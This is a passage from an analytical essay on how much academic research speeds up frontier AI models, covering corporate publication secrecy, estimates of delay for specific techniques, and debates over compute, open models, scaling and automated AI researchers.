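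Some of the withheld work would not have helped competitors build better models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions papers that made Google's own models look weak. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes a similarly heavy review process to the publication Transformer, but most of the comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Reviews focused on appearance are weaker evidence that a company is hiding techniques.

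The restrictions started before 2025. In 2023, Google decided to publish AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in products, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that leading companies were asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told him that big companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked, a change that a count of papers would miss.

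The 2026 evidence mostly concerns what companies disclose about their models. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the most advanced models are now the least transparent. In October, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic want some control over what outside safety evaluators publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can see more than most outsiders, but these rules make them an unlikely source of information about training methods.

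The blog Roughly Daily describes a study of 317 AI start-ups that had reached billion-dollar valuations. More than half had never published a paper with one of their own researchers as first or last author. This is poor evidence of growing secrecy, because many start-ups sell products built on other companies' models and never did much research. The study also leaves out older companies such as Google.

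### How secrecy distorts the estimates

When a company already has a method but keeps it secret, academics who publish the same method look more important than they were. A publication embargo can also reverse the apparent order of discovery. Suppose a university paper appears in March and a DeepMind paper on the same method appears in July. The university seems to have led by four months, but if DeepMind held its paper for six months, its researchers had finished it in January.

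Secrecy hides academic influence when companies use public methods without saying so, as DeepSeek could have done with its modified copy of vLLM. It can also hide companies' own discoveries. Outsiders can't tell which causes the larger error. Hidden discoveries probably matter more for methods that need a lot of compute, since companies have more opportunity to discover them, while unacknowledged use probably matters more for software and small improvements that nobody bothers to mention.

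The delay also differs between companies when one of them keeps a method secret. If OpenAI has the best model and already uses a technique its rivals lack, an academic paper describing that technique doesn't help OpenAI but may save a rival a year. The paper narrows the gap between companies without improving the best model. Forecasts of when the best model will reach some level should therefore use the leader's delay, and forecasts of how many companies will reach it should use the followers' delays.

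### Ranges for three techniques

These ranges combine the evidence above with guesses about the delay. The last column shows the loss that remains after companies find the technique themselves.

| Technique | Delay | Time behind while it is missing | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 3 to 18 months | 0.9 to 7.6 months | 0 to 1.8 months |
| Tülu 3's version of reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0 to 2 months | 0 for OpenAI; at most 2 months' delay to any capability elsewhere | About 0 |
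| Attention for translation | 2 to 24 months | Too uncertain to estimate | 1 to 24 months |

For FlashAttention, the low case uses a gain of 1.15, r = 6, a delay of three months and no compounding. The high case uses a gain of 1.7, r = 3 and a delay of 18 months, and assumes that 10% of later progress depended on FlashAttention. In the high case, companies would start 5.8 months behind and be 7.6 months behind by the end of the delay. A gain of 1.7 may be too high for frontier models, because attention takes up a smaller share of the computation in a much larger model trained on texts of the same length.

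The range for Tülu 3 is based on the assumptions that OpenAI needed nothing from the report and that other companies could have learned the method from DeepSeek's R1 paper in January 2025. DeepSeek had previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, the same week the Tülu 3 report came out, so it probably would not have been delayed either. This kind of training produces a large gain, but the report's effect is small because the delay is short.

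For attention, the low case assumes that companies would have adapted DeepMind's mechanism within two months and that half of later progress in language models depended on attention. The high case assumes a delay of two years and that all later progress depended on attention. The high case is almost certainly too pessimistic, since researchers would have kept improving recurrent networks. Nobody has measured what those networks could have achieved with the effort that went into Transformers.

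## The dispute over the critical path

The ideas in most academic papers are never used in a large model, and companies would probably have found some of the successful methods themselves within months. People who accept both points still disagree about whether academic research leads to better models sooner, and about what the record of academic research implies for AI systems that do research.

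### Companies with more ideas than compute

The case against academia starts from a shortage of compute. Suppose a company's researchers have 200 plausible ideas and enough compute to test 20 of them at scale each year. An idea from a university helps only if it replaces one of those 20, and only by as much as it improves on the idea it replaces.

Suppose a company has 200 ideas but can test only 20, the gains from ideas follow a bell curve around zero, and the company can pick out the best ones. Doubling the supply to 400 ideas would raise the total gain from its 20 tests by 18%, while keeping the 200 ideas and doubling the number of tests to 40 would raise it by 60%. Such a company has more to gain from buying chips to run more tests than from reading papers for more ideas.

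Company researchers seem to make this argument mostly in talks and conversations. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) recalls hosting a Google researcher over a decade ago who essentially told the audience that new deep learning methods stopped mattering with enough data and compute. Raffel, an academic who used to work at Google, wrote the essay because students still come to him in despair after hearing something similar from colleagues in industry. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has reportedly attributed 95% of progress to being able to run big experiments quickly.

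Nathan Lambert of Ai2 told Turing Post that everybody he talks to sees plenty of easy improvements left. His examples, none of which requires a new idea from a university, include enlarging a dataset that has already helped, filtering it better, and writing faster GPU code.

A good idea also has to work with the rest of the system. One method may need the network's intermediate results in a particular format, while an existing optimisation saves time by keeping them in another. Engineers then have to drop one or find a way to combine them. DeepSeek similarly gave up a newer attention method to keep its outputs identical. Academics who have never seen a company's code can't plan for such problems.

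The argument is weaker for methods that save compute without changing the model's output. Companies could test FlashAttention without a large training run, and using it left them more compute for other tests. The argument also doesn't account for academia's possible influence on the company's own 200 ideas, although many of the company's researchers trained at universities and still read academic papers. It is strongest for a typical new optimizer or architecture, which takes a lot of compute to test and will probably fail.

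### Rare ideas and long lags

Defenders of academia usually point to exceptional work, and the bell curve leaves almost no room for it. Suppose instead that ideas ten times as valuable are only about 30 times as rare. The same calculation then favours more ideas over more tests:

| How the gains vary | Total gain from twice as many ideas | Total gain from twice as many tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around zero | +18% | +60% |
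| A few ideas worth far more than the rest | +59% | +26% |

Nobody has measured which row is more accurate. The Transformer dominates estimates of past progress, which suggests the second, although Google developed it, partly from academic work. Both rows assume that companies can recognise the best ideas in advance. Retests of published methods suggest that small experiments are better at eliminating bad ideas than at identifying the best ones, so the benefit of more ideas is probably smaller than in either row.

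*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, claims that academics invented nearly all the core technologies underpinning AI. It mentions the founding of Stanford's AI laboratory in 1963 and the creation of AlexNet in 2012. The claim is hard to reconcile with an academic share of 17% to 33% of recent pretraining techniques, unless "core" refers mainly to older ideas.

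Past success may also be a poor guide, because companies now have far more resources than universities. Klyman and colleagues report that academia produced the most notable models every year until 2014. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100 GPUs and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Google's first Transformer cost less than $1,000 to train, while Gemini Ultra cost almost $200 million in 2023.

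Klyman and colleagues want governments to keep investing in public-sector AI, with universities in a leading role. Stanford could benefit from such a policy, which is a reason to check their historical account carefully but doesn't make it wrong. The attention mechanism and the LSTM are good examples of the contributions they describe.

However, the value of rare ideas from curious people is a better argument for funding researchers than for matching companies' hardware. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises the National AI Research Resource against treating computing power as the primary way to support AI researchers. It recommends that such programmes also teach researchers to work with modern algorithms and manage AI infrastructure, or support projects that connect AI with other parts of computer science. CSET still worries about leaving the best technology to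 a few centres with enormous compute budgets.

Large ideas can also take years to affect models, as attention and the delta rule did, and training researchers takes years too. With lags of three to five years, halving academic research in 2027 would barely affect the best models before 2030. People setting research policy therefore have to consider effects that someone forecasting the next two years can almost ignore.

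### Open models as a way back

Lambert agrees that academia has lost influence but expects it to recover through open-weight models, which he calls "the engine for the next ten years of AI research". In the interview, he put the best of these models six to nine months behind closed ones and saw no reason for the gap to close, because closed developers have more compute and can buy more data.

But academic work on post-training shows that researchers don't need the best model to try something new.

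Lambert's example of a slow success is Mamba, an architecture that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state, much as linear attention does. Early Mamba models did well on pretraining benchmarks but generated poor text. Researchers had to change a few settings and find the right balance between Mamba and ordinary attention layers. About two and a half years passed between the excitement over Mamba and the spread of hybrid models. Lambert says he doesn't know how anyone would predict such a delay.

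Researchers still need money even when they have open models. Lambert says Ai2 spent millions of dollars on synthetic data for Olmo 3, much of it through a federal grant for a supercomputer. He also sees a risk that academic work will drift further from the frontier as companies spend more.

Academics would still depend on what companies choose to release. Lambert says Chinese developers publish their weights partly because American companies won't send data to servers in China, and he doubts that these developers have found a better business model than Meta had with Llama. NVIDIA has a clearer reason to keep releasing models, since research on open models helps it sell GPUs.

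Lambert builds open models for a living, so he has a stake in their importance, but he thinks academics will find it hard to make a mark by improving on current Transformers unless they have unusual resources and industry connections. He sees these at some laboratories at the University of Washington, Stanford and Berkeley, and advises everyone else to choose a less crowded subject or one that will take longer. His view of typical incremental research is therefore quite close to that of the sceptics in industry.

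### If compute stops paying

Sara Hooker, formerly vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, expects small-scale invention to become more valuable because making models larger now improves them less reliably. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes a decades-old debate over whether bigger is always better. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that it often isn't. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

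In the essay, Hooker also blames the belief in scaling for pushing academics to the margins of AI and for causing companies to stop publishing. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach (2026) concludes, hopefully, that skills that don't need a billion-dollar data centre will now matter more. He quotes Hooker's remark that less reliable gains from compute make her field "interesting again".

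Comparing models by parameter count overstates how much less compute the small ones needed. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per training token, Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. That is still a large reduction, but Hooker's list of improvements that need little compute includes distillation, which relies on a larger model as a teacher.

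Her argument is strongest where scaling is least efficient. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a graph in which halving the loss, from 6 to 3, takes a million times as much compute. On that curve, ten times the compute reduces the loss by only 11%. A new method that reduced it by 10% would do as much as about eight times the compute, and a university might find one with very little hardware. Still, diminishing returns alone don't show that scaling is over, because companies may find even a small fall in loss worth paying for.

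Hooker also argues that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict performance on real tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho) supports this with existing data, in which task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Researchers who can afford only small models have the same problem, because they can't be sure their results will hold on large ones.

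AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* calls it "premature" to declare the death of model scaling, and criticises industry leaders for changing their minds about it. Some developers are still making their models larger. Moonshot nearly tripled the number of parameters in its largest model between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. In *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, Hooker told Kahn (2026) that most companies wouldn't attempt fourfold annual growth. Moonshot's increase was smaller than that, but it suggests that the company still thinks size helps.

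The study by Mertens and colleagues supports Hooker's argument more strongly for models below the frontier, where efficiency gains were large, than for frontier models, where compute mattered most. Hooker could be right about what most users need but wrong about what determines how fast frontier models improve.

She also has a financial stake in being right. The $50 million is for her start-up, Adaption Labs, which wants models to adapt to a task without expensive retraining. One of its methods chooses among small add-on models for each request and another changes the probabilities of possible outputs, both without changing the main model's weights.

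Even if invention becomes more valuable, universities may not benefit most. Kahn reports that Jerry Tworek left OpenAI and David Silver left Google DeepMind to found companies that are also looking for new learning methods. Academic grants are tiny by comparison. In *The changing space of optimization*, a talk Hooker gave while at Cohere, she counts more than 150 grants from the company's research laboratory, worth over $200,000 in total, or roughly $1,300 each.

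### Research that companies aren't meant to use

Raffel accepts much of what the sceptics say about methods. He co-wrote the Google study in which most Transformer modifications failed to help in a new codebase, and he thinks the brittleness of deep learning research is "nothing to be proud of". He also isn't surprised that some methods matter less at larger scale, and cites "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's essay on the success of general methods that exploit more compute.

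But most researchers and practitioners work with fairly small models, so a method that reliably helps at that size is useful to many people even if OpenAI never needs it. Getting the same performance for less money is valuable too. Raffel adds that tight budgets force people to be creative, and that the results sometimes do scale to larger models.

Raffel mainly objects to the idea that academic research exists to serve industry, and much of his laboratory's work is deliberately not meant to. One programme aims to let decentralised communities build powerful models together without a central corporation. A former colleague at Google told him the project was remarkably suitable for a university because large companies wouldn't do it. More recently, Raffel has become interested in the risks of AI, where the research may work against companies' interests.

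Raffel doesn't object to academics who want to improve frontier models, but suggests that they consider whether they could do so more effectively at a company. This is a large concession, because a forecaster can accept everything in his essay and still give typical academic work a very low weight. A good part of that work isn't aimed at speeding up the frontier.

Raffel is right that usefulness to companies is a bad measure of research as a whole. A paper showing that a model is dangerous may be excellent even if it delays the next release. But when universities seek public money on the grounds that their research keeps a country competitive in AI, it is fair to ask whether anyone uses the results.

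### What the disagreements are about

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Who thinks what |
|---|---|---|
| Do many small-scale methods fail to help large models? | Very little | The industry sceptics think so, and Raffel agrees |
| Are larger models bringing less reliable gains? | Factual | Hooker thinks so; AI as Normal Technology considers it too early to declare scaling dead |
| Can academics influence the frontier through open models? | Factual | Lambert expects them to; the sceptics would reply that integration still happens inside companies |
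| Does a benefit in ten years count? | Time horizon | It matters to Klyman and colleagues and to Lambert, but hardly affects a two-year forecast |
| Is academic work valuable if the typical paper has no effect? | Meaning of "typical" | The sceptics look at the ordinary paper, and defenders of academia at the exception |
| Should research be useful to companies? | Purpose | Raffel rejects this as a general standard |

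Much of the argument over the "typical" paper is needless and arises because people mean different things by the word. Suppose academics publish 1,000 papers, of which one brings the next frontier model forward by three months and the rest make no difference. The median paper contributes nothing, the average contribution is 0.003 months (about two hours), and the whole field contributes three months. All three figures are accurate, but only the total measures how much closing the field would delay the next model.

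Forecasters usually need to estimate the effect of a marginal change. If funding falls by 10%, the loss depends on whether funders cut ordinary projects or the exceptional one. Funders can't reliably tell these apart in advance, so the expected loss is 10% of the three months, or about nine days. It would be smaller if they could identify even some of the weak projects.

### From academics to automated researchers

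Researchers now cite the record of academic research when they debate how quickly AI could automate its own development. Thousands of academics already run small experiments, but most of their results never reach frontier models. If their work adds so little, a company might gain little from thousands of automated junior researchers unless it also had more compute.

Forecasters debated this inference online in January 2025. The sceptical side argued as follows:

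1. Compute limits progress more than the time of engineers does.
2. Small experiments are poor predictors of what will work in a large model.
3. Combining a new method with everything else in a large system needs senior researchers, who understand the whole of it.
4. If companies badly needed more junior labour, they would have hired it already. They could also draw on academics and open-source developers, who try a great variety of small experiments.
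5. AI systems below the level of the best researchers would therefore speed up the work perhaps twofold, but not tenfold.

The other side replied that most of the work is engineering, and that fast engineers do much more than run extra experiments. For example, they can reduce the compute each experiment needs or make experiments easier to set up. The other side also argued that companies can't hire the equivalent of AI workers, because no human engineer works ten times as fast, around the clock, for almost nothing.

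They also estimated that, at prices from around the end of 2024, 50 copies of a leading model, each working a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000 a year. Spending the same amount on GPUs would have given each copy roughly one rented H100 for the hours it spent waiting, which resembles the position of an academic with very few GPUs. The defenders of automation expected companies to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AI workers. That would give each copy several GPUs, but still far fewer resources than a senior researcher has.

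The comparison with academics has an obvious weakness, since automated researchers would work inside the company:

| | University researcher | Automated researcher inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Company code and unpublished results | Usually no access | As much access as the company allows |
| Aim of the work | Often a publishable paper | Usually an improvement to the next model |
| Integration into a large training run | Rarely possible | Part of the job |
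| Compute | A few GPUs that the company doesn't pay for | A share of the company's own supply |

The first three differences favour the automated researcher. A university student has little reason to spend six months making an existing method work with DeepSeek's code, and has no access to that code. An automated researcher could work on this full time. So the poor record of academic methods partly reflects missing access and different incentives, and automation could remove both obstacles.

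The last difference has the opposite effect. Academics run experiments on their own chips, so their failures take no compute from a company, whereas an automated researcher's failed experiments use compute that the company could have used for something else.

### Labour and compute in the same formula

Economists describe this problem by asking how well one input can replace another. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies a standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model:

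Y = [α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the rate of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and K is compute for experiments. The parameter α sets the weight of labour, and ρ sets how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is below zero and compute stays fixed, the rate of progress has a ceiling, however much labour the company adds.

With α = 0.5, and both inputs starting at 1, holding compute constant gives these rates of progress:

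| ρ | Half the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit as ρ approaches zero) | 0.71 | 3.2 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 2 |

The values for half the labour are nearly the same in every row, but the ceilings are very different. So forecasters who knew exactly how much progress would slow if half the academics left would still know very little about the effect of a huge increase in labour. The formula also treats all labour as equally good, which further weakens any inference from academics to automated researchers.

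Adding researchers may bring diminishing returns even without a shortage of compute. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who must keep up with one another's discoveries before they can add their own. In its high-information version, the speed of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Ten times as many researchers would make progress 3.2 times as fast, because each would spend more time catching up. The paper also cites real-world evidence that progress per researcher is slower in larger fields. This penalty could be smaller for AI systems, because they may read papers much faster than people and copies in one company could share what they learn.

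Lambert was also sceptical in 2025, for partly different reasons. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he argued that companies had too little compute to let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. He expected them to spend most of it on known ways to improve the next model. He also described research as messy and said that progress depends on intuition and time spent looking at data. While working on Tülu 3, for instance, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find and doubted that such discoveries would come from optimising a score.

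An automated system could find such effects by trying many datasets, so luck alone isn't a strong objection. But each attempt needs a training run and a broad set of tests, so the argument again depends on compute.

### The evidence from 2026

OpenAI's reports on its own research are the best available test, and they partly support each side. Its agents can do most of the monitoring of training runs without help, but academics rarely do this work at frontier scale. No one could therefore have predicted from the academic record how useful agents would be at it, and the people who stressed engineering in 2025 were right to look beyond small experiments.

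The sceptics' argument has held up better on ideas. At OpenAI, ideas still came mainly from people, although Codex had begun to help develop some of them. OpenAI also expects compute to become a tighter limit, which fits the sceptics' argument.

None of these figures measures how much sooner the models arrived. A task that an AI model completes without help may save an engineer five minutes or a week. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has a commercial reason to present it as useful. However, the low success rates on some tasks make the reports more believable.

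The effect on the schedule could be modest. If half the time between an idea and a production run is spent waiting for experiments to finish, agents that did all the remaining work instantly would make the process twice as fast. If they also made the experiments a quarter shorter by writing better code, it would be about 2.7 times as fast. Going much further would require far fewer experiments, much shorter ones, or more compute to run them in parallel.

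The academic record is therefore decent evidence that many small, unconnected experiments would do little for frontier models. But it is poor evidence about what agents could contribute by integrating methods, repairing training runs and making better use of a company's chips.

### What would change the picture

Better evidence would come mostly from companies' internal records, but outsiders could observe some of it:

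- **For the sceptics in industry:** Companies publish logs of the ideas they tested at scale, and ideas from outside rarely enter the queue or pass the tests. It would also help their case if a deep cut to academic research had no visible effect on new open-weight models after five years.
- **For the defenders of rare ideas:** A university group publishes a method that replaces a major part of the Transformer, and dated company records show that nobody there was close to finding it.
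- **For Lambert:** Frontier developers confirm that they adopted methods which academics had first developed on open-weight models. If developers stopped releasing weights and academic influence then fell further, that would support him too.
- **For Hooker:** The best models stop using more training compute but keep improving at the same rate.
- **For fast automation:** A company increases its agents' work tenfold while holding research compute constant, and the compute-equivalent gain from a year's research rises several-fold. If the gain less than doubled, compute would look like a hard limit.

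Another sign Lambert proposed watching is how companies divide their compute between research and serving customers. He reasoned that if automated research produced benefits quickly, companies would prioritize it over customers. The sign is imperfect because companies also need revenue to buy more chips, and serving customers may be the quickest way to get it.

None of these observations would count against Raffel's view. Even if academic research made no difference to frontier models, he would still want universities to study AI's risks and how to build AI without large companies.
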